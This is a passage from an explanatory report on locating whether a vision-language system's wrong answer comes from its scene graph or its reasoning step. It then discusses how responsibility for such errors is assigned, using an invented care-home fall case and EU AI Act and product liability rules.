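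In the second case, the reviewer finds nothing to correct in the graph, which has all four objects and all three correct triples, but the system answers "a plate". In ten reruns with the same graph, it gives that answer nine times. The question has one right answer and the reference answer is correct, so the fault lies in the answering step.

The developer still has to find out whether that step misread the graph or ignored it. Editing one triple, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier, helps. If the developer replaces the glass with a book and the system still answers "a plate", it has probably ignored the graph. If it answers "a book", it can use the triple, so something about the original graph or question must have caused the error.

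This assumes that the answering step does not receive the photograph. If it does, the model may get the plate's position wrong again despite the corrected graph, and the developer would then attribute a perception error to reasoning.

### Annotated graphs in place of generated ones

Applying the method to many questions gives an estimate of how much accuracy a system loses because of its graphs. In *Graph Against the Machine*, Lusha, Chiatti and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison on 1,048 multiple-choice questions from STAR, using Gemma3 4b, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters, for every step. Chiatti also led the workshop that produced the proposal for scene graphs.

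In one set-up, the model answered directly from video frames. In two others, it first turned the frames into scene graphs, either one frame at a time or all together, and then answered from the graphs alone. In the last, it answered from STAR's annotated graphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Source of the answer | Interaction | Sequence | Prediction | Feasibility | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
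| Video frames | 48.0 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| Annotated graphs | 58.0 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 62.8 |
| Graphs generated frame by frame | 40.3 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 32.7 | 37.1 |
| Graphs generated from all frames together | 31.0 | 26.1 | 27.6 | 26.4 | 27.9 |

Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. Accuracy was barely higher with the graphs that the model generated from all frames together.

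Replacing the better set of generated graphs with annotated ones raised accuracy from 37.1% to 62.8%, a gain of 25.7 percentage points. With 1,048 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about four points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This is a net gain, so if any answers became wrong with the annotated graphs, more than 25.7% of the questions went from wrong to right.

Even with annotated graphs, 37.2% of the answers were wrong. Better graph generation alone would therefore leave this system with many errors, most of them presumably from the answering step. Lusha and colleagues, however, hypothesise that a drop of "8–10 %" comes mainly from the generated graphs, not the answering step. That figure doesn't match the 25.7-point gap between annotated and generated graphs. They may instead have meant the 8.6 points by which the frame-by-frame graphs fell short of the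 video frames.

They also report that for 12.3% of all questions, the frame-by-frame graphs produced the right answer when the model got it wrong from the video, and treat this as a sign that the two methods complement each other. Random guessing would do at least as well, because the model got 54.3% of questions wrong from the video, and choosing randomly among four options would get a quarter of those right, or 13.6% of all questions.

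On one older graphics card, generating the graphs frame by frame and answering the questions took 53 hours, or about three minutes per question, compared with 14 hours for answering from the video.

Lusha and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. They used one small model and short clips, and they note that the generated graphs left out objects and attributes needed to answer some questions. A larger model would probably produce better graphs and reason better from them, so the split between the two kinds of error could be quite different.

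The annotated graphs also had an advantage because STAR's questions were generated from them. According to *STAR*, a program filled question templates with data from the annotations, then found each right answer by following a series of operations on the graph. The graphs therefore contain the facts needed to answer the questions, in the same vocabulary. A person who corrected a generated graph by watching the video might miss some of those facts or use different words, so ordinary correction would probably gain less than 25.7 points.

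When given annotated graphs, the model did best on prediction questions, which ask what a person will do next, even though these should be among the hardest. This may be because the annotations concentrate on objects the person interacts with, which narrows down the next action.

The annotations also weren't all made by people. *STAR* took the relations between people and objects from an existing dataset, but used a detection program for relations between two objects. It then inferred more relations from these. For example, if a person is on a chair and the chair is to the left of a table, the person is also to the left of the table. If the detector got the chair's position wrong, the error could have carried over into the person's position and into a reference answer.

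### The same test with captions and synthetic images

*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati et al., 2026) used written captions instead of graphs. Five VLMs attempted physics and geometry problems from the diagram, from their own caption, and from a caption written by people. The recovery rate is the share of a model's failed problems that it solved when given the human caption.

| Model | Physics, after failing with the diagram | Physics, after failing with its own caption | Geometry, after failing with the diagram | Geometry, after failing with its own caption |
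|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 21% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 3% | 49% | 58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 3% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 9% | 14% | 48% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 11% | 6% | 58% | 55% |

Recovery rates vary so widely that a developer cannot assume a rate measured on one model or kind of image applies to another. In geometry, correct captions fixed more than half of the failures of some models. In physics, most models still failed with correct captions, which suggests that the errors came from their reasoning.

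Jaiswal and colleagues do not report how many failures the models would have solved on a second attempt with the same input, so the lowest recovery rates, such as 3% or 7%, may be partly or entirely due to chance rather than the caption.

They interpret Gemini's 0% in geometry as pure reasoning failure. But Gemini's overall accuracy in geometry was lower with the human captions (67.0%) than with its own (71.4%). The models' captions also had to cover the principles that govern the diagram, which is already part of solving the problem. Replacing such a caption therefore removes some of the model's reasoning along with its perception errors. A scene graph leaves less room for such reasoning, although a model can still work out the answer while it writes the graph.

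The study also examined which reasoning errors accompany which perception errors. In physics, calculation errors followed about 40% of perception errors, whether the model had misdescribed the scene, misexplained it or misread a value. In geometry, a misapplied concept followed just under half, again regardless of the type of perception error. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that perception errors spread indiscriminately into the reasoning. But the pattern would look the same if the models made these reasoning errors at a steady rate, with or without a perception error. The order of two mistakes in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the first caused the second, and replacing the faulty caption or graph is a better test.

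*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares images and scene graphs as a basis for spotting laboratory hazards, such as a chemical spill, using seven VLMs and 1,207 synthetic images. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. The dataset's graphs are the version without labels that name an object's hazards.

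| Model | Image only | Image, with the model writing a graph first | Image and the dataset's graph | The dataset's graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Claude's score rose from 0.70 to 0.86 when it received the dataset's graph instead of writing its own, and to 0.94 when it received that graph without the image. The image may have led Claude to depart from the correct graph, which is a reason to withhold the image when testing the answering step.

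These graphs had an advantage similar to STAR's. GPT-5 wrote both the graphs and the hazard labels from the same written scenarios, and an image generator then drew the pictures from the graphs. The graphs also contain only the objects and relations that the scenario needs. A model that receives one does not have to detect the objects or work out which of them matter, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to better perception.

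### Why shares of blame depend on the order of repair

A developer may want to state how much of a system's inaccuracy comes from each step. When the steps interact, there is no single answer. Take a system with these invented accuracies:

| | Original reasoning | Repaired reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Original graph** | 40% | 50% |
| **Repaired graph** | 65% | 100% |

Repairing reasoning means replacing the answering step with something that always draws the right conclusion from a correct graph, such as a fixed rule. The order of repairs changes how much of the lost accuracy is attributed to each step, even though the errors are the same. Repairing the graph first raises accuracy from 40% to 65%, so the graph accounts for 25 points and reasoning for the remaining 35. Repairing the reasoning first raises accuracy from 40% to only 50%, so reasoning accounts for 10 points and the graph for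 50.

One remedy is to average each step's contribution over the two orders. The graph's share is then (25 + 50) / 2 = 37.5 points and reasoning's share is (35 + 10) / 2 = 22.5 points, which add up to the full 60-point gap. This average is called the Shapley value, and it extends to systems with more than two steps. It treats the steps evenly, but it is a convention for dividing the total and doesn't describe what happened in any particular case.

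If no repair turns a right answer into a wrong one, repairing the graph alone fixes 25 of the 60 failures in every 100 questions, and repairing the reasoning alone fixes ten. Even if these are all different questions, they total 35, so at least 25 failures disappear only after both repairs. Naming one step as the cause of those failures would be misleading. A team that repaired only the graph generator would see no improvement on them and might wrongly conclude that its graphs had been fine.

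The system that *STAR* used to diagnose errors gives a real example. It detects objects and relations, builds a graph of the whole situation from them, and answers by running a program on that graph. Averaged over the four types of question, its accuracy was:

| Parts replaced with annotations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.7% |
| Objects | 38.2% |
| Objects and relations | 44.0% |
| The whole graph | about 100% |

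*STAR* concludes that building the graph is the bottleneck, because that step accounts for the last 56 points of accuracy. The two detectors, which are replaced first, account for about 13. But if the developer replaces the whole graph first, accuracy rises from 30.7% to about 100%, leaving no errors to attribute to the detectors. The graph matters most in either order, but its share is 56 points when it is replaced last and 69 when it is replaced first.

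Lusha and colleagues repaired only the graph, so their 25.7 points correspond to the first order in the invented example. To calculate the graphs' share in the other order, they would also have had to run a reliable answering program on the generated graphs. That share would be larger than 25.7 points if many questions involved both bad graphs and bad reasoning.

### Finding the relevant part of the graph

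A correct graph can still lead to a wrong answer if the model picks the wrong part of it. Pratama, Han and Ding (2026) treat selecting the relevant part as a separate step in *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs*. Their February 2026 benchmark, ViLCaR, separately scores whether the model identifies the relevant information, whether its reasoning connects that information to the answer, and whether the answer is right.

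The reference for the first two scores is a graph that contains only what is needed to answer the question correctly. A VLM drafts it, other vision programs check it against the image, and a language model removes the unnecessary parts. The graph also includes assumptions that are not visible in the image, for example that a decorated cake suggests a wedding.

Pratama and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary prompts and with prompts that included such graphs:

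| Score (0 to 1) | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | 0.458 | 0.488 |
| Reasoning | 0.652 | 0.690 |
| Right answers | 0.763 | 0.768 |

With graphs in the prompt, the share of right answers hardly changed and the score for relevant information was still below one half, even though the table uses the best of several ways of including the graphs. These gains are too small to support the paper's conclusion that the model's failures stem mainly from a lack of structured guidance and not from an inability to reason.

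Their separation of the steps is more useful than that conclusion. The model answered about 76% of questions correctly with a relevance score of only 0.458, so a right answer is poor evidence that the model used the right information. But the low score may exaggerate the problem, because the benchmark checks the model's written reasoning for relevant facts, and the model may have used some without writing them down.

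In the second worked case, the graph was correct but the system answered "a plate". A developer can extend the replacement procedure by cutting the graph down to the triple (glass, on, table) and asking again. If the system now answers "a glass", it can draw the conclusion from the relevant triple but had trouble finding that triple among the others. If it still answers "a plate", finding the triple was not the only problem.

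### Whether people can find the cause

Unlike a developer, who can rerun a system many times, an ordinary user usually has only the explanation on the screen. Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, studied whether lay people could use explanations from scene graphs to identify why a household robot failed to pick something up, for example because a credit card was underneath a newspaper. The simulated images contained on average 13 objects and about 30 spatial relations.

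The program turned the graph into a sentence in one of two ways. The unranked version listed every relation of the object that the robot was trying to pick up. The ranked version included only the relations that a trained classifier judged most likely to explain the failure. Ninety people without robotics expertise, 15 in each of six groups, diagnosed 16 failures without help and then 16 others with their group's explanation, if any. Two groups received explanations from error-free graphs, one ranked and one unranked, and two received the same kinds from generated graphs. Of the other two groups, one received an older, vaguer type of explanation (such as "the credit card is occluded") and the other received none.

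Across all failures, people with ranked explanations improved significantly more at identifying the cause than those with unranked explanations, older explanations or none. This held for both generated and error-free graphs. When a failure had several spatial causes, only ranked explanations from error-free graphs led to a significant improvement. Das and Chernova note that the unranked explanations contained extra relations that hid the true cause.

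The result supports showing users a few relevant triples instead of the whole graph. It is less direct evidence about tracing a model's errors, because participants were looking for an obstacle in the scene, such as the newspaper, rather than a mistake in the robot's perception or reasoning. They also read sentences and did not see a drawn graph.

A more recent study, *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to locating a faulty step, though in a different kind of graph. In ComfyUI, an image-generation program, users connect models and operations into a workflow, where nodes are processing steps and edges carry data between them. Some incompatible connections cause a crash, while others silently produce a wrong image. Ma, Xue and colleagues built a checker that identifies the conflicting nodes and tested it with ten people who had at least three months'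 experience with such workflows.

Each person examined 12 workflows, eight of them faulty. For half the workflows, they had the graph, a description of the intended result, information about the model files, and the output image or error message. For the other half, they also had the checker's report.

| | Graph only | Graph and report |
|---|---|---|
| Located the fault | 14 of 40 (35.0%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
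| Chose a valid repair | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Recognized a valid workflow | 19 of 20 (95.0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Experienced users with a complete graph of the system missed about two thirds of the faults. Both conditions included the same graph, so the report made the difference, and the study does not show whether the graph contributed anything. Participants also chose repairs from a menu, which is easier than devising them. In ordinary use, the checker would often have nothing to report, since it detected only 66.4% of the faults that Ma and colleagues injected into other workflows.

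The workflow graph had one advantage over a scene graph because it included the faulty step as a node. A scene graph of the table has nodes for the glass and the plate but none for the step that produced the answer. An interface for tracing errors therefore needs a second, simpler display of the system's steps, from the photograph to the graph to the answer. This display could mark a step as suspect once the replacement test points to it.

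### When the answer did not come from the graph

The replacement procedure needs an intermediate graph. If a VLM answers "a plate" and then writes a graph containing (plate, on, table), correcting that graph and asking again shows only how the model responds to the new prompt, as with the edits described earlier.

The false triple is still a useful hypothesis about the cause. A developer can test it by asking the same VLM more questions about the photograph, such as what the woman is holding and whether the plate is on the table. If the model repeatedly answers that the plate is on the table, misperception becomes more likely. If it repeatedly answers that the woman is holding the plate and the glass is on the table, an error in the answering step becomes more likely. Neither result is conclusive, because each question starts a new run that may differ from the one that produced the error.

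The developer can also rebuild the system so that every answer comes from an intermediate graph alone. This makes the new system's errors traceable but does not explain errors the old system made. The change can also make errors more frequent, as it did for Gemma3 4b on the STAR questions.

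## Deciding who answers for the error

Once a developer has traced a wrong answer to one step of a system, who is accountable for the error still depends on who controlled that step, what they could have foreseen and what duty they had to prevent harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises what American law generally requires for negligence: a duty, a breach of that duty, a factual cause, a close enough connection to the injury, and damage. A scene graph mainly provides evidence about the factual cause.

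### A fall in a care home

In an invented case, a care home has cameras in its corridors. Every 30 seconds, a VLM turns the latest frame from each camera into a scene graph, and a fixed rule alerts a member of staff if the graph contains (liquid, on, floor). At 14:02 someone spills water. At 14:09 a resident slips on it and breaks his hip. The system stored 14 graphs of that corridor between those times. They include the floor, a drinks trolley and two chairs, but no liquid, so nobody received an alert.

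The alert depends only on the graph, so the error arose before the rule ran. But the missing node has several possible explanations, and different people would be responsible depending on which is correct.

| Possible explanation | Who controlled it | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed a puddle that was visible in the frames | Developer | Saved frames and model version |
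| The care home had not installed an update that fixed the problem | Care home | Update notices and installation dates |
| The prompt listed hazards to look for but left out liquids | Whoever wrote or changed the prompt | The prompt and its history |
| Glare or a badly aimed camera hid the puddle | Installer, or whoever moved the camera later | Saved frames and the camera's settings at handover |
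| Someone deleted the liquid from the graphs | Whoever made the edit | Original graphs and edit history |
| The clock was wrong, and the graphs date from before the spill | Whoever maintained the clock | Times from an independent source |

The number of graphs that omit the liquid helps identify the cause of the error. Suppose the system detects puddles in 80% of the frames that show one. If its misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 0.2¹⁴, or about one in six billion. Frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so the misses are not independent and more likely share a cause, such as the camera's angle, the prompt or a kind of puddle that the model rarely recognizes. If graphs from the same camera included a spill the week before, and nobody has changed the angle or the prompt since, those two causes become less likely.

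### What the graphs prove about each party

The developer trained the model and decided when to release it. The graphs prove that the system did not report the liquid, but they do not prove that a careful developer would have prevented the omission. An investigator needs the saved frames to find out whether there was anything to detect, and can then rerun the same model version on those frames with the same prompt and settings. Pre-release tests show what the developer could foresee. If the model missed 40% of clear water on shiny floors in those tests, the developer knew about the risk and should have told the care home. If the tests did not include liquids, the question is whether a company selling a floor hazard detector should have included them.

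The care home is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It had a duty to keep its residents safe before it bought any cameras, and the graphs don't show how it fulfilled that duty. The relevant records are the developer's instructions, earlier reports of missed spills, staff rotas and cleaning schedules. If the home stopped its hourly floor inspections when the cameras arrived, against the developer's written advice, it would bear much of the responsibility, even though the technical error arose in the model.

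The installer controlled the position of the cameras. The graphs can suggest that this camera was badly placed, for example if none of its graphs has ever included an object on the floor. Saved frames would confirm this, as would the result of a simple test at handover, in which the installer pours water on the floor and waits for an alert. The installer also needs a record of the camera's position at handover, because a cleaner may have knocked the camera later.

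The stored graphs show what the system produced, not what the employee monitoring it saw, so they can't establish whether she was at fault, though she is the easiest person to blame because she was on duty. She might have noticed the water if her screen displayed this corridor at a legible size for seven minutes, but not if it displayed only alerts. The log has to include what her screen displayed and when, how many other cameras she was responsible for, and any edits she made. The system must also keep the original graphs, or nobody can tell whether she deleted a correct node after a series of false alarms.

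Timing determines whether any of these failures contributed to the injury. If staff usually respond to an alert within two minutes, an alert at 14:03 would probably have prevented the fall. If the resident had slipped 20 seconds after the spill, he would have fallen even with a perfect detector, and the system fault shown in the graphs would not have caused his injury.

A care home has a good privacy reason to delete its video quickly and keep only the graphs. But without the frames, nobody can establish whether the puddle was in view. One compromise is to delete routine video after a short time and keep the recordings from before and after every accident.

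### Answerability, gaps and misplaced blame

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) defines accountability as answerability and gives three conditions for it: authority recognition, interrogation and limitation of power. In the care-home case, the home accepts the authority of a public inspectorate, which can question the home and restrict its activities. The VLM is not accountable in this sense. It will produce text if someone asks why it missed the liquid, but it cannot accept an obligation to answer or bear the consequences of a bad answer.

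Novelli and colleagues also divide accountability into seven features. For the fall, the context might be the care of residents, the range the missed liquid, the agent the care home, the forum the inspectorate, the standards the rules on floor safety, the process a formal inquiry, and the implications a fine. The graphs provide information about the missed liquid and can serve as evidence in the inquiry, but they do not determine who has to answer, to whom, or by what standard.

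Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that traditional ideas of responsibility fail for machines that learn. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour because that person could control and predict it, and learning weakens both abilities. The care home could face such a gap in responsibility. Suppose the developer tested the system thoroughly, the installer aimed the camera correctly, the home followed its instructions and the monitor's screen displayed only alerts, but an unusual reflection caused the model to miss the water. The resident would have a broken hip, but complete records would show that everyone had acted reasonably.

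Although this is a gap in fault, the law can still require someone to pay. Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways of assigning an AI system's share of the fault to the company that deploys it. A court could treat the system like an employee, whose wrongful acts the employer often has to pay for, or like a product, for which some laws impose liability without negligence. Good records also make it harder to claim a gap where there is none, because "the AI missed it" is a much less convincing excuse when the records show that someone skipped a test.

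While Matthias is concerned that nobody will be responsible, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that the wrong person will be. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the care home, that person would be the monitor. A scene graph could make her position worse, because the home could argue that the graph gave her a way to check the system. But with 20 cameras each producing a new graph every 30 seconds, she would have only 1.5 seconds to check each graph.

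*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations given after a decision can misdirect blame in two ways. A system that offers reasons may look like an agent that acts on them, so people may blame the system and overlook its designers. An explanation may also make it seem that the people subject to a decision had control over it when they had none. Designers choose what the explanations contain, so they could exploit both effects. The paper says less about users, such as the care home and its staff, but notes that they may be held responsible in place of designers because they are close to the harm.

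The greater danger with scene graphs is probably that they give an impression of control. Triples such as (chair, near, door) do not sound like a person's reasons for acting, but a screen full of them suggests that someone was in a position to check them.

However, records can expose developers and deployers as well as monitors. Lima and colleagues themselves recommend a framework by Cobbe and colleagues for keeping records from the decision to commission a system, through its development and use, to any later investigation. In the care home, those records might show that managers bought the cameras to save money on inspections, or that the developer knew about the problem with clear water. The graphs without a liquid node are good evidence that the system gave the monitor no warning. But she benefits only if she can obtain the records, and the developer and the care home hold most of them.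 Either may prefer to release only those that help its case.

### Experiments on blame

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments with a total of 1,153 people to test whether explanations shift blame. In one, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant. The rejection came with no explanation, an explanation that she lacked experience, or an explanation that she was rejected because she was a woman. The explanation about experience made no significant difference to how much people blamed the system, its developer or the company using it. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system. The pattern was broadly similar in an experiment with 406 people about a hospital's AI system and a patient with heart attack symptoms.

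These results do not support the idea that explanations shift much blame to machines. The experiments could have missed a smaller shift, because the researchers chose the sample size for the first one to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. The content of the explanation mattered more than its presence. A graph that omits an obvious puddle might likewise increase blame for the developer, but the explanations in these experiments were short texts. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

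Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to blame that people first assign to an AI system. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which included a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. Of the 190 people in the main analysis, 69 (36%) gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. Participants then learned that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three parties.

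Three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript but differed in the second. The table gives their percentages.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

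Participant A gave the AI system's entire share to the company. Participant B scaled up the other three shares in proportion, multiplying each by 100/(100 − 15). Participant C reduced the company's share and gave the victim and the user far more than proportional scaling would have.

When the AI system was no longer an option, the share of fault given to the victim, the user or both increased in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it. Proportional scaling explains many of these increases, but in 26 of 95 answers the victim or the user received more than scaling would predict. The experiment had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI system available both times, so some of the changes may reflect inconsistent answering. Even so, an accident report that blames only "the system" for the missed liquid leaves readers free to reassign the fault later, perhaps to the resident for not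 looking where he was going. A better report names the organisation that controlled the failed step.

Naming the developer may also reduce the blame placed on the person closest to the accident. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people rated the human user lower on causality and blame when the story included a developer, while their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. The drop in the user's ratings was significant when the AI had medium agency and smaller when it had little.

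Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether each party had contributed to the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to do so. These questions resemble those about control, foresight and duty in the care-home case. When one party ranked above another on the answers, it received at least as much fault in 84.0% of 381 comparisons. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37.3% of 287 comparisons. The questions are therefore useful for deciding who is more at fault, but much less useful for setting exact percentages.

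The experiments closest to the monitor's position involve radiologists, who also check images with help from AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

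By analogy, people might blame the monitor a little less if the graphs omitted the liquid. If the graphs contained (liquid, on, floor) but the rule failed to send an alert, people might blame her for overlooking a triple that was never on her screen. Telling people the error rates could also affect the outcome. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

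The order of events also affects whether people blame the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a study from March 2026 with 282 participants. In the case they judged, the AI flagged a scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also looked beforehand. A log with only the final decision would not distinguish these two situations.

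All these participants were lay people judging written cases. In some countries, court-appointed experts determine liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) begin *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* by asking whether the American findings apply in those countries.

### When users blame themselves

People who depend on a system may also blame themselves for its errors. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six blind or low-vision people in the United States who use AI tools to identify objects and describe scenes. When a tool got something wrong, participants often assumed they had taken a bad photograph. One described the problem as "garbage in, garbage out" and mentioned poor lighting and holding the camera too close or too far away.

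Some of the photographs may really have been bad, and interviews cannot show how many. But the users had no way to tell whether the photograph or the model was at fault. Sakib and colleagues argue that this protects the model from scrutiny, and recommend that systems distinguish bad input from model errors at each step.

A scene graph does not make this distinction. If the graph of a photographed table lacks the glass, the photograph may be blurred or the model may have missed a clearly visible glass. The app would need to check image quality separately and speak the result, for example "The photo is sharp, but I am not sure what is on the table." If the app stored this result with the photograph and the graph, the user would have evidence for a complaint. In the care home, the same check would help to separate the installer's errors from the developer's.

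### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act's main duties on records and oversight apply to high-risk systems. An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

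The care home's system may not be high-risk. Annex III includes uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not spill detection. The system could be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. If the home also used it to evaluate staff performance, that use would come under the employment section of Annex III.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (identifying people from a distance by features such as their faces). A provider of another kind of high-risk system might therefore comply without recording what the monitor's screen showed.

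Article 13 requires the provider to make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system.

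Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The oversight requirement gives some protection against the moral crumple zone. If the Act applies and the home puts an untrained employee in charge of 20 cameras, the home has breached its own duty, regardless of what she overlooked.

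Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if the deployer based it on the output of an AI system covered by most of Annex III. The resident probably could not use this right, because a missed puddle is not a decision about him. The monitor might, if the home dismissed her based on the output of a system that evaluates staff. The home would then have to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision to dismiss her, and a graph of the corridor would cover only a small part of that.

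The resident's claim for compensation is more likely to depend on the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a fall-prevention system is, the court must take into account any failure to do so.

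The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form.

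Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It must presume that a defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Frames that clearly show the puddle and graphs that omit it would support the resident's claim, but the court would still have to decide whether the failure was an obvious malfunction.

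The directive applies to manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain. The care home and the monitor only use the product, so other national law determines their liability. The installer could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the system outside the developer's control. Carelessness by the home does not reduce what the developer owes the resident, but national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the home.

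Disclosure under Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the resident claims against the developer but the care home stores the graphs, he may need another legal route to obtain them. He generally has three years to start proceedings from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company liable for it, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. The home should therefore preserve all the records as soon as an accident happens.

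A scene graph could contribute something to each of these duties, but it does not fulfil any of them by itself.

| Duty | What a scene graph could contribute | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: logs | The objects and relations the system produced at each moment | Other relevant events, such as alerts, failures and changes to the system |
| Article 13: information for deployers | Examples of typical errors, such as missed clear water | Measured accuracy, known limitations and instructions |
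| Article 14: human oversight | Short statements that a monitor can compare with the video | Controls for disregarding the output or stopping the system |
| Article 26: duties of deployers | Material for monitoring and incident reports | Competent staff with time and authority, and preserved logs |
| Article 86: explanation | The observations on which a decision relied | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
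| Product Liability Directive: disclosure | A readable summary of what the system detected | Frames, test results, model versions and design documents |

Each stored graph should also have a label stating how the system produced it, because a court could easily mistake a post-hoc graph for a record of what the model used.

### Models that assign responsibility

Some models use graphs to assign responsibility in the cases they process, which is different from deciding who answers for a model's own error. *SKG-VLA* (Li, 2026) presents such a model for customer complaints. The model takes the customer's account, screenshots, order data and the company's rules, then predicts who is responsible and what the company should do, such as give a refund. Its "scene knowledge graph" represents the whole complaint, with nodes for evidence, events and policy clauses as well as objects.

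Training a 3-billion-parameter model with these graphs raised the score for assigning responsibility from 81.44 to 86.03 out of 100. The score is an F1 averaged over the responsibility categories. It measures agreement with labels that a language model drafted and people reviewed, so it does not show that the judgements are fair.

An ordinary scene graph lacks these policy clauses. When Li removed them from a smaller version of the model, its average score on complaints with images fell from 83.61 to 81.37. A graph of the care home's corridor likewise has no node for the home's duty to inspect the floor or for its contract with the installer. An investigator could add such nodes, but would have to take them from laws and contracts, not from the video.
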